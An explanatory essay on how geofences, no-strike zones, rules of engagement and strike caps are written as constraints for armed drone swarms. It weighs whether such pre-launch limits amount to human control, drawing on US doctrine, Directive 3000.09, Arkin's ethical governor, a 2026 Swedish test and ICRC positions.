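# Encoding geofences, no-strike zones and engagement rules as constraints on drone swarm missions

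## What a swarm mission contains and how its limits are written down

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate with one another and receive their task as a group, without one pilot per drone. No commander can steer every aircraft in a swarm, so some militaries, companies and researchers propose that people control its use of force by writing limits, before launch, on where the drones may fly, what they may strike, for how long and how often.

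The limits on a swarm mission, and their names, come from several fields. In aviation, a geofence is a boundary in space, and sometimes in time, that an aircraft must stay inside (keep-in) or outside (keep-out). In military targeting, a no-strike list records protected places, such as hospitals and schools, that a force may not attack, and planners draw a no-strike zone around each one. Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against what a force may use its weapons. Engineers write these limits and the mission's goals in a form that software can read, called a mission specification.

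### Commanding a group instead of piloting each drone

The operator of a drone swarm gives a task to the group and software divides the work, whereas the pilot of a single remotely operated drone chooses where it flies, where its camera points and when it releases a weapon. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, defines a swarm by communication between its drones, which alter their behavior in response to one another. He distinguishes this from "drones en masse", where many aircraft fly together but people coordinate all their actions, either live or through a script. If a swarm loses an aircraft, the rest can rearrange themselves to cover its share of the search, while in a mass of scripted drones the gap remains until a person fills it.

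The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a program called *OFFSET*, since ended, that aimed to let small infantry units direct upwards of 250 small aircraft and ground robots through one interface, using touch, voice and gesture. An operator who gave each of 250 machines ten seconds of attention would need almost 42 minutes to check them all once.

How a swarm divides its work affects where its limits must be stored. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) describes two centralized arrangements, in which a leader either commands every drone or passes tasks down through layers, and two decentralized ones, in which the drones either vote or bid for tasks, or react to their neighbors. A central planner makes behavior easier to plan in advance, but the swarm depends on it. A decentralized swarm has no single point of failure and needs less communication, but it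 is harder to predict because each drone acts on local information. A central planner can hold the mission limits for the whole swarm, whereas every aircraft in a decentralized swarm needs its own copy.

### The lists and maps that came first

Armed forces wrote limits of this kind long before drone swarms existed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on targeting, defines the no-strike list as covering whatever international law or the rules of engagement protect from the effects of military operations. The current editions date from 2024, according to the references in the U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026), but web access to current joint publications requires a military access card, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025), a chart of the series. An older edition of the no-strike procedure, the Joint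 Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), is public, though some details may have changed since.

In that edition, an analyst starts the list by querying a US intelligence register of facilities, where every entry has a function code (43410 for a hospital). Selecting a country's entries with protected codes produces a rough first list. Military units, allies and other government departments then nominate further places. A nomination should include an outline of the site, and its coordinates must be as accurate as those of a target. The Defense Intelligence Agency looks for errors such as duplicate names and wrong codes, the regional command coordinates the list with its lawyers and coalition liaisons, and the combatant commander, the senior officer for the region, approves it. Before any attack, the unit has to check its target against the latest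 version.

A listed place can lose its protection, for instance if the enemy stores weapons in a school. Normally only the combatant commander or a designated representative may take it off the list. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow exceptions when troops are taking fire from the place, or when intelligence confirms its military use and the strike cannot wait. Under the Geneva Conventions, hospitals lose their protection only after a warning has also been ignored.

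The list also includes places that the law does not protect from attack. In NATO, the alliance's governing council designates the entries, and Germany attached a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016) to make clear that attacking a listed place does not always break the law, because the place may be listed for policy reasons alone.

Lawful targets can carry restrictions too. A separate restricted target list names targets that a force may attack only in certain ways, for example because it would lose a source of intelligence by striking them. Elements of the joint force nominate targets for the list, and the joint force commander approves the nominations unless higher authority has already directed the restriction. Commanders also mark areas on the map where fire is restricted. A no-fire area bars all fire and its effects, unless the headquarters that established it grants an exception or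 an enemy inside it attacks friendly troops. A restrictive fire area permits fire under stated conditions, and fire that exceeds them needs the agreement of the headquarters that established the area.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005) gives guidance for US operations worldwide, and the Secretary of Defense or the President can add rules of engagement for a particular operation. The added rules also specify who may approve a strike and how much expected civilian harm requires a decision at a higher level. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander on what the rules mean.

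### Estimating the harm from a strike

A collateral damage estimate forecasts the injury and damage a strike may do to civilians and civilian objects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce the process to five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there protected people or objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon or method spare them and still achieve the objective? If not, how many civilians will the attack probably harm? Is that harm excessive for the military advantage, and does the decision belong to the next higher level of command?

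An analyst draws a hazard area around the target, with a radius that depends on the weapon. If no protected object lies inside, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If one does, the analyst moves to the next of five levels, which uses a smaller radius but sets tighter conditions on the weapon, such as a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground. Through level 3, the threshold is a less than 10 percent chance that an unprotected person standing in the open would be seriously wounded. Level 4 uses structural damage to nearby buildings, and at level 5 the analyst estimates casualties.

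The radius has to absorb aiming error as well. The method combines the delivery error of the weapon with the error in the target's location by taking the root of the sum of their squares:

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

Each term is the radius that contains 90 percent of cases. A delivery error of 3 meters and a location error of 4 meters give a total error of 5 meters. The official radius tables are password-protected, but the teaching slides in *Targeting* (Van Hoofstat, 2017) give example radii of 500 meters at level 1, 200 at level 2, 100 at level 3 and 20 at level 4.

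For moving targets, analysts may measure the radius from each protected object near the target's possible route, rather than from the target, and treat any strike inside that area as high risk. The area is effectively a no-strike zone. This method suits a swarm because its planners may not know before launch where the targets will be.

US Air Force analysts must complete an accredited course and pass an examination before they can make these estimates. When time is short, a forward observer or aircrew may make the estimate instead, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a "degraded mode". Even the full method leaves out passing cars and pedestrians that nobody could predict, and its results are "perishable".

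The 2015 method also compared expected casualties with a cut-off number in the rules of engagement. The Pentagon has since dropped that number from its doctrine. In Defense Daily, Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that without something like it, no one has to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon maintains that its estimates are rigorous.

### Five kinds of limit

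Commanders already write some limits for machines. According to Verbruggen, the commander of a ship with Aegis, a naval air-defense system, creates a doctrine for each mission that restricts what the system may do, while operators of the Patriot missile system choose among a few preset modes. A swarm needs something closer to a doctrine written for each mission, as with Aegis. The limits on a swarm fall into five kinds.

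Limits of place and time are the easiest to check. A drone with a position fix and a working clock can check whether it is inside a given area and time window without recognizing anything on the ground. Checking where a weapon will land is slightly harder, because that also depends on the target's position, which is measured with some error.

Enforcing a limit on the number of strikes doesn't require recognition either, only counting. This is trivial for one aircraft, but the drones in a swarm have to share the count.

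To enforce a limit on the type of target, software has to decide from sensor data that a shape is a tank and not a tractor, and it can be wrong even when every position and clock reading is right. The last kind of limit, a condition on release, may require either a measurement or a judgment. An altimeter can check "Release only above 100 meters," but "Do not release if people are standing near the vehicle" requires interpreting an image.

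The difference matters because most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, according to a footnote by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The footnote gives no figures and covers only strikes by conventional forces up to 2015. Still, it suggests that the limits a drone can check most reliably do not guard against the most common cause of these incidents.

Planners must also decide whether each limit is a hard constraint, which the software may never break, or a soft one, which it may break for a penalty that is weighed against other goals. In targeting practice, the recommended attack heading for a guided bomb is a soft constraint because it is optional. The no-strike list resembles a hard constraint, but it has exceptions for troops under fire and for urgent strikes, which people apply by judgment. If a programmer enters a no-strike zone as a hard constraint, the software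 will not apply those exceptions unless somebody writes them in as well.

### One mission, written twice

An invented mission makes this concrete. A commander expects enemy armored vehicles to cross a stretch of country with a hospital in it, and has twelve armed drones to stop them. The order might read:

> Twelve drones will search a box 4 km from west to east and 3 km from south to north, and attack only armored vehicles found there. The mission runs from 14:00 to 14:40. Stay inside the box. Stay at least 500 m from the center of the hospital, and strike nothing within that distance. Make no more than four strikes in total across all twelve drones.

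The same order as a table of limits:

| Kind | Limit | What a drone needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Stay inside the 4 by 3 km box | Its own position |
| Place | Stay out of the 500 m circle around the hospital, and strike nothing inside it | Its own position and, for a strike, the target's |
| Time | Operate only during the 40-minute window | A clock |
| Type of target | Armored vehicles only | A sensor and software that classifies what it detects |
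| Number of strikes | At most four by the whole swarm | A count shared by all twelve drones |
| Conditions on release | None in this order | Nothing |

All the limits in the table are hard constraints. Stopping the vehicles is a goal, which the swarm may fail to achieve. Someone has to settle the table's content before programmers can express it as a behavior tree (a branching structure of conditions and actions) or in temporal logic (a formal language for rules about time).

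The 500-meter circle around the hospital has an area of about 0.8 square kilometers, so it closes between 6 and 7 percent of the box. Its radius matches the coarsest of Van Hoofstat's example radii, which leaves a wide margin for a small warhead. But the order measures from the center of the hospital, while the US method measures from the edge of a protected object. If the building is 200 meters long, a strike just outside the circle could land 400 meters from its end wall. The term "armored vehicle" is also too broad, since it fits an armored ambulance or one of the commander's own personnel carriers. And with no condition on release, nothing in the table would stop a strike on a tank beside a crowded bus if both were more than 500 meters from the hospital.

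The law of war applies to each strike whatever the table contains. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan and decide on a strike to do what is feasible, given the information reasonably available at the time, to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

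The target-type row is an attempt to apply the principle of distinction, and the hospital circle, the time window and the cap of four strikes can all serve as precautions. No row covers proportionality. The commander may have judged before launch that four strikes on armor in this area would be worth the expected harm, but could not have known about the bus.

At 14:00 the commander knows the box, the hospital, the deadline and the maximum number of strikes, but not which vehicles the drones will attack or who will be near them. This leaves open whether a person can control what the swarm kills by writing this table.

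## The case for treating limits set before launch as human control

Supporters of written limits argue that a commander who decides where, when and against what a swarm may use force has controlled that force, even if nobody approves the individual strikes.

### Control by orders and boundaries

Armies already work this way. An infantry officer gives a platoon an area, an objective and rules of engagement, and the soldiers decide when to fire. A no-fire area binds every gun crew in range, and no one calls headquarters before each round. Supporters see the order to the twelve drones as the same kind of order. BAE Systems' *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (2026), a company article about a controller for drone swarms, describes the change as one "from operating drones to commanding outcomes", in which the operator defines the objective and the swarm works out how to reach it.

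Verbruggen, writing for a network of European think tanks in 2019, defines "human control" as the extent of human influence on the outcome of a mission. She borrows the idea that control is a mechanism for achieving a commander's intent from Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36. She avoids "meaningful human control", a phrase popular in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, because even its proponents disagree about what it means. By her definition, a limit set before launch can be a form of human control over a later strike, provided that it changes what the swarm does.

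It also matters which people have influence. Verbruggen reports an argument that Aegis reflects the intent of the mission commander, while Patriot's preset modes reflect the intent of designers and testers. A swarm flying on factory settings would still be under human influence, but little of that influence would be the commander's.

Verbruggen herself warns that decentralized swarms are unpredictable and that cheap drones have poorer sensors and weaker computers. She also doubted that machines would understand an operator's goals in the foreseeable future. That doubt is less convincing now that language models interpret instructions well and BAE Systems' controller takes spoken or written orders. But carrying out an order is easier than noticing when the commander would not want it carried out. A platoon ordered to destroy a tank would probably hold its fire if the tank were beside a crowded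 bus, even if the order did not mention buses. The drones would attack unless someone had anticipated that situation before launch.

Researchers could measure influence in Verbruggen's sense directly. Commanders would write limits for a swarm, run it through many simulated missions, and mark each strike they would have refused. The share of strikes marked would indicate how far the limits fell short of the commanders' intent. If commanders with different intentions wrote different limits and the swarm still struck the same targets, the limits would hardly count as control.

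### Why supporters distrust approval of each strike

The usual alternative is for a person to approve every strike, but supporters of written limits argue that this approval is nominal at swarm speed. If twelve drones each find a target within the same minute, one operator has five seconds for each decision. DroneXL (2025) quotes Lorenz Meier, chief executive of the drone software company Auterion, as calling the modern kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) "simply too fast for manual coordination". Meier adds that humans make the decisions while software carries out most of the work, but he does not specify which decisions he means.

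Staffing every drone in a swarm would take many people. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three to six people behind a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike by one small drone, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides to attack. At that rate, the invented mission would need 36 to 72 people.

Opponents of AI targeting worry about speed too. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that such targeting may outpace human checks, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Even an operator who has time may not use it well. Verbruggen describes people who formally decide to strike but have lost track of the situation, or who accept a machine's recommendation without examining it.

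Radio links are the other weakness. Bondar and Mande point out that most uncrewed systems depend on a continuous link to an operator, which electronic warfare, terrain or distance can break. If every strike needs approval, an enemy with a good enough jammer can stop the whole swarm from striking. Limits stored on board still apply when the link is lost.

The argument from speed is weaker than the argument from jamming, because commanders can slow a swarm down but cannot restore a jammed link by writing a rule. The invented order allows four strikes in 40 minutes. If the drones spaced them about ten minutes apart, a person could examine each one properly, but the swarm would lose some targets.

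Neither argument shows that written limits work. Even if approval is poor control, limits may be too. BAE Systems' article opens with the question of whether an operator can trust a swarm not to "overstep". It then describes an easy-to-use interface and drones that reorganize after losses, but does not explain what would stop the drones from overstepping.

### Limits that people can review, test and audit

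A written limit exists before anyone acts on it, so people other than its author can examine it. At noon, the commander's lawyer can read the order to the twelve drones and point out that "armored vehicles" includes armored ambulances. Engineers can run the same limits through thousands of simulated missions and check for violations. After the flight, an investigator can compare the logged positions, times and strikes with the limits that were in force. By contrast, when an operator approves a strike in five seconds, the log may record the time and the approval but not what the operator noticed or overlooked.

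This is probably the best of the three arguments, but this audit checks only whether the swarm obeyed its limits. A strike on the tank beside the bus would pass, since the drones obeyed every limit in the table. Reviewers must catch such an omission before launch, which depends on their reading the limits correctly. Researchers have tested in experiments how well people do this.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

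The United States has written part of this view into policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. It also sets conditions under which the armed forces may develop and field such systems.

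One of those conditions is that testing, training and doctrine must give "sufficient confidence" that a system will complete its engagements within a time frame, geographic area and other relevant constraints consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If the system cannot stay within those limits, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose one of the twelve drones starts an attack at 14:39, but headwinds will keep it from reaching the target until 14:41, a minute after the window closes. Under the directive, it must break off or request operator input. If the enemy is jamming the link, the drone must break off because it cannot reach an operator.

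The standard in this clause is the commander's intent, which written limits only approximate. Software can check whether it is past 14:40, but not whether a strike matches an intention that nobody wrote down. A swarm could therefore stay within all its programmed limits and still fail the directive's test. The Department of Defense recognizes this kind of failure, since its definition of an "unintended engagement" includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

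The directive treats a system as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a class of targets does not, even if the class is a single model of tank. The order to attack "armored vehicles" covers a class, so the twelve drones would be an autonomous weapon system.

Such a system needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions are mainly supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming attacks, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Before development, the reviewers must verify that the design can keep engagements within the intended time and area. Substantial changes to the algorithms, the intended targets or the operating environment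 require a new review.

Other provisions support the argument from review and audit. Tests must look for unanticipated emergent behavior, which matters for swarms because a group can behave in ways that none of its members do alone. Technologies and data sources must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them. However, the three officials approve a weapon and a concept for using it. They do not see the geofence or the no-strike zone around a hospital for a particular mission, and the commander and staff determine how carefully those are set.

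Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither the 2012 directive nor its 2023 successor makes clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is, or who decides. Because the wording is vague, it is compatible with the view that a geographic box, a deadline and a list of target types are enough human judgment, but nobody can cite it as proof of that view.

The text may also have changed. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and yearly reviews after that. Its stated aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to a letter from Senator Gallego (2026), who questioned whether 90 days left enough time to analyze the risks to US troops. Bondar and Mande note that the memorandum also requires controllability, meaning that people can monitor an AI system's actions and correct them. Limits set before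 launch would not meet that requirement by themselves.

Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, written after the memorandum, still gives January 2023 as the date of the last update. As of December 2026, the 2023 text is the latest confirmed version. The Pentagon may have issued a new one since, which could have changed or removed the clause on time and area.

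### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software that would apply such limits at the moment of weapon release. He described it in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, and built a prototype with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan in 2009. He called the software an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. When the robot's ordinary control software generates an attack, the governor allows or blocks it.

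People prepare the governor before the mission by encoding the laws of war and the rules of engagement as constraints. Prohibitions forbid force in some circumstances, such as near a cultural landmark, and obligations require it in others, such as against a designated kind of target inside a designated zone. Each constraint includes its origin and a plain-language description alongside its logical form, so that a lawyer can see which rule the logic is meant to express.

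In flight, the governor turns sensor readings into logical statements, such as "the target has been identified" or "the target is near a landmark". When the control software proposes an attack, the governor first checks the prohibitions and blocks the attack if it violates any of them. It then looks for an obligation that applies and blocks the attack if it finds none, because in Arkin's design the absence of a prohibition is not enough to justify killing.

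If an obligation does apply, the governor estimates the harm to civilians. It searches through the available weapons and release positions for a combination that keeps the expected harm acceptable given the military necessity of the target, and if there is no such combination it blocks the attack. In simplified form:

permission to fire = (no prohibition violated) AND (at least one obligation applies) AND (an acceptable way to attack exists)

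Permission to fire starts as false and becomes true only if all three conditions hold, so the system withholds fire by default. A human operator can override the result and takes responsibility for doing so.

The governor would handle the tank beside the bus better than the table of limits would. The tank is outside the hospital circle and the order calls for attacking it, so the first two conditions hold. The third could still stop the strike, provided the sensors recognize a bus full of people and somebody has assigned a value to destroying the tank. Arkin's design therefore includes a form of the proportionality judgment that the table lacks, but turns it into a calculation whose terms people must set in advance.

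The main criticism is that the facts fed into this logic may be wrong. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, argued that no available sensor or software could reliably tell civilians from combatants, least of all in wars where fighters wear no uniform. If a governor's input wrongly identifies a target as a combatant, the result will be a wrongful killing even though the logic is correct. Sharkey also argued that a machine cannot compute proportionality, because no agreed scale exists for weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

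Arkin replied that the fair comparison is with human soldiers, who also misidentify people and sometimes kill out of fear or anger. He pointed to a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. He expected robots to do better than people in narrow, well-defined missions, though not to be perfect, and he supported a moratorium on their use until they could.

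This reply changes the question into one that experiments could answer by giving soldiers and machines the same scenes and counting wrongful attacks. Arkin's prototype did not answer it because it ran in simulation, which can show that the logic blocks an attack when its input includes a cemetery, but not that a drone would recognize one. The comparison with soldiers also does not settle whether a commander controls the result, because a machine could make fewer mistakes than a platoon and still make some that its commander could not foresee.

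### The Swedish demonstration of January 2026

Software has since chosen a target and struck it in a live test. The software came from the Swedish company Scaleout and ran on board a small BAE Systems drone called ALMA. The fullest account is InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) on the technology site TechRadar. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* lists Scaleout among the 2025 participants in DIANA, NATO's program for new defense technology.

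The drone flew over a snow-covered test range and detected several objects. The software identified and located them, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and steered the drone to it. The drone then dropped an explosive charge. People had defined the mission, set the parameters and pressed the button that started it. A pilot stood by, connected to the drone throughout, and did not intervene.

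The details of the strike come from press reports. According to InternetUA, the press release by BAE Systems Bofors, the company's Swedish arm, describes a three-day event in Karlskoga with about 20 startups and technology firms but does not mention the strike. BAE Systems' article on commanding swarms, published four months after the test, does not mention the strike either.

It was also not the first weapon to find its own target. InternetUA cites the Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, which can detect and attack radars whose positions nobody knew at launch. Supporters of written limits can cite the Harpy as a precedent, but a radar emits a signal that reveals it, whereas the Swedish software had to interpret its sensor data and then rank what it found.

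The test shows that detection, ranking and attack can all run on a small drone within parameters that people set. It provides very little evidence of reliability, because one success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5 percent. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, testers would need at least 299 successes in a row. A drone that failed 1 percent of the time would have a just under 5 percent chance of achieving that. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those of the trials.

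InternetUA's account provides even less evidence about the limits, because a drone that finds its best target inside the permitted area doesn't have to break them to attack it. A proper test would put a more valuable target just outside the boundary and an ambulance inside it, then cut the link and see what the drone attacks. InternetUA does not describe such a test.

A single drone also has no other aircraft to coordinate with. The same month, according to Auterion (2026), one operator in Florida commanded three strike drones that destroyed three targets at once. That test did involve several aircraft, but three drones under one operator's command are still far from twelve that divide the targets among themselves and share a limit of four strikes.

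## The case that limits need supervision, and the case that they cannot replace human approval

In the Swedish test, a pilot stayed connected to the drone while it attacked. The invented order to the twelve drones gives nobody that role. Some critics of such orders would accept the limits if a person also watched the mission and could stop it. Others think a person must judge each attack beforehand, however carefully the commander writes the limits.

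### Limits with a supervisor

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants autonomous weapons to be both limited and supervised. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not choose the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike.

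The law of war places its duties on people, so a person has to judge whether each strike is lawful. If nobody can intervene after activation, that person has to make the judgment beforehand. The ICRC concludes that the attack legally begins at activation, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree. By then, the user must have assessed every strike that could follow, anywhere in the area and at any moment of the mission, and allowed for all reasonably foreseeable changes.

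The commander of the twelve drones must therefore judge, at 14:00, every strike on an armored vehicle that could happen in a 12-square-kilometer box over the next 40 minutes. A larger box or a longer window would add possible strikes, eventually more than anyone could think through. The ICRC argues that this assessment is possible only with limits on area, duration, target type and number of strikes.

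The ICRC explains the limit on target type at most length. A tank or a warship is a military objective "by nature", and it will almost certainly still be one when the drone arrives. A civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed is a military objective only while they use it, and a drone looking for such trucks could hit a similar one full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a soldier who is wounded or surrenders becomes protected within seconds. A white flag is ambiguous too, since some states treat it as surrender and others only as a request to talk.

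The ICRC holds that limits are not enough, because instructions issued in advance "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions". Attackers also have a duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, so the user must be able to monitor the weapon, intervene and switch it off in time. The ICRC does not accept speed as an excuse, since the law may require the attacker to choose a slower weapon if it would let a person intervene and using it is feasible.

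According to the ICRC, a human operator currently supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and the familiar examples defend a ship or a vehicle against incoming missiles, with the operator close by. Supervising a swarm that is searching for tanks behind enemy lines is harder, because it depends on a radio link that the enemy will try to jam.

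When a user cannot supervise a weapon, the ICRC says it must destroy or neutralize itself, with a backup feature that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose. A mechanism that shuts the drones down at 14:40 is a limit set before launch, so for a jammed swarm the ICRC is closer to the supporters of written limits than its general position suggests. They differ mainly on how narrow the limits must be. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, which rules out a geofenced area that contains a hospital.

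The ICRC also objects that complex swarms may behave in ways that emerge only from the group, so people can predict their effects only as probabilities. It concludes that such swarms, if based on machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature and so unlawful under any limits. That conclusion seems hasty, because armed forces already plan ordinary strikes with probabilities, such as the 90 percent error radius in US damage estimates. The important question is whether testers can establish the probabilities for the conditions in which the swarm will fight.

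The ICRC also uses landmines as a precedent. In 1996, states agreed to fence and monitor minefields and to limit how long mines stayed active. A year later, most states judged these limits insufficient for mines triggered by people and banned those mines. The comparison is weak on duration, because a mine can remain dangerous for decades and a small drone's battery lasts for minutes or hours. It is stronger on target recognition, because a mine cannot tell a farmer from a soldier and a drone may not be able to either.

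An earlier report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), divides control into three types. A user can restrict the weapon, for example its targets, area and running time; control its surroundings, with barriers or warnings that keep civilians away; or supervise the weapon and intervene. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* summarizes the report as requiring a combination of the three. The commander of the twelve drones cannot realistically fence off a road in enemy territory, so only limits on the weapons and human supervision remain.

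The SIPRI and ICRC report also warns, in a passage quoted by Verdict, of more distance "in time, space and understanding" between a decision to use force and its consequences. Limiting a mission to a smaller area and a shorter period reduces the distance in time and space. It does less to improve understanding, because a commander can know exactly where the drones are without knowing which objects their software will mistake for a tank.

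### Moral boundaries for a machine

Engineers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, the roads, weather and traffic that a car's software can handle. Outside it, the human driver is responsible. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues propose a "moral operational design domain", which covers what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. Their simplest example is a hammer, which can injure a person but ought only to drive nails. They apply the idea to cars and hiring software, not weapons.

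The drones have both kinds of boundary, one on what they can do and one on what they should do. They can fly and recognize vehicles across most of the box, but they should strike in only some of the situations they meet there. For example, they can hit the tank beside the crowded bus, but they should not.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to define the moral domain explicitly and build in ways to keep the system inside it. They suggest geofencing for physical conditions and, for interactions, something like flight envelope protection, which blocks a pilot's command if it would take an aircraft beyond its safe limits. They have no equally firm method for moral conditions, which people disagree about and cannot put numbers on, so the edges of the domain "will remain blurred". They therefore want people to decide when the system should depart from its boundaries, and to be free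 to decide that it should not be used at all.

The ICRC wants a supervisor because circumstances change after launch. The argument from blurred boundaries implies that the swarm would need a supervisor even if nothing changed, because the commander could not have drawn the boundaries exactly before launch.

Supervisors must also be capable of supervising. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a principle from research on human-machine systems, which in short form is:

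ability to control ≥ authority to control ≥ responsibility

An operator who has five seconds to decide on each strike can hardly use the authority to refuse, so it would be unfair to hold that operator responsible for a bad approval. The same is true of a supervisor whose link is jammed. Responsibility would then fall on people who were able to act, such as the commander who wrote the limits. Supporters of written limits can welcome this conclusion, but it holds only if at least one person understood what the system could do and what effects it might have.

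### A person's judgment on each attack

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School, argued in 2012 that a machine should never make the decision to kill a person. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes his conditions for a legitimate decision. The person who verifies a target and starts the attack must have enough time to deliberate, be well trained and informed, and be accountable for the result. Asaro compares the decision to a legal judgment. A court's written laws still need someone to interpret them and weigh the facts of each case, and few people would let a machine pass a death sentence just because it applied the criminal code without error.

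One argument for human approval is that a boundary treats everyone inside it alike, while the reasons for sparing someone often depend on that person. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. The law still protects him if he wants to sell them for personal gain, but if he is helping the enemy, he is a lawful target for as long as he does so. Video of the theft would look the same in both cases, so a human operator who had only the video couldn't tell them apart either. Human judgment helps here only if the operator has other information or the time to look for it.

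The rest of the argument concerns dignity, so better information does not answer it. On this view, a machine that kills a person because sensor data match a profile treats that person as a pattern, even if the strike is accurate and lawful. The coalition Stop Killer Robots calls the reduction of people to data "digital dehumanisation" and lists it among its main issues on the page of its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*. The campaign calls for new international law to ensure human control over force.

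The campaigners do not ask for a person to approve every strike on every kind of target. *Target profiles* (2020), by coalition member Article 36, proposes a ban on systems that target people. For systems that would still be permitted, it proposes legal duties to understand the weapon and to control the time, duration and location of its use. The campaigners and the ICRC therefore hold similar positions on attacking an unattended radar.

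A tank is a harder case because it has a crew. A ban on weapons that target people directly would still let the twelve drones attack armored vehicles, although each strike would probably kill several soldiers whom nobody had considered individually. The ICRC has a legal reason to treat vehicles differently from people, since software can recognize a tank more reliably than it can recognize a combatant. The argument from dignity doesn't justify that distinction, so anyone who fully accepts that argument should want a person to judge each of the four strikes.

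Asaro's conditions rule out the hurried approval that supporters of written limits also criticize. But his conditions imply that the commander should slow the attack down or call it off, while supporters of limits would make the decision before launch.

### How defenders of limits reply

Devitt proposes a way to make that earlier decision carry moral weight. Patients can write an advance care directive to tell doctors how to treat them if they later cannot decide for themselves. A commander could similarly write an "advance control directive", with full deliberation and legal advice, for moments when events will move too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow. The commander would then be accountable for what the weapons do under it.

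Such a directive would satisfy Asaro's demands for time and accountability, since the commander could spend a week on it. Asaro's demand for information is harder to meet, because the commander may know a lot about the enemy's vehicles and the road but cannot know about the bus. The medical comparison also fails on consent. Patients write directives about their own bodies and bear the consequences if the wording fits the situation badly, whereas a commander's directive decides what happens to other people.

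Defenders also reply that armies have never judged each life individually. An artillery crew that shells a trench does not know who is in it, and nobody asks the gunners to assess each soldier. If that can be lawful, the defenders argue, a drone should not have to meet a higher standard. The answer from the ICRC's account of autonomous weapons is that the gunners' commander chose the trench and the time of the attack, and could compare the expected harm with the expected gain. The swarm's commander chose only an area and a category of target, not the specific target or time of each strike.

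The reply is more convincing when the limits are tighter. A swarm sent for ten minutes against one column of tanks on an empty road is hardly different from an artillery strike, but the same swarm over a town for a day is very different, even if both missions use the same software and kinds of limit.

Defenders can also appeal to outcomes, as Arkin did. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the UK Parliament, Enemark writes that proponents of autonomy generally claim it will lead to ethically better results than human control. Even if tests confirmed this, the argument from dignity would remain, because it does not depend on how many mistakes humans or machines make.

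### What the Geneva talks settled

States have discussed these questions for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose members decide by consensus. In March 2026, according to ThePrint, the draft text of the convention's expert group proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" for systems that select and engage targets by themselves. Supporters of all three positions could accept that wording. A government could argue that a good set of limits is the appropriate control over a heavily jammed front, while Asaro could say that a person must always make the decision where people will die.

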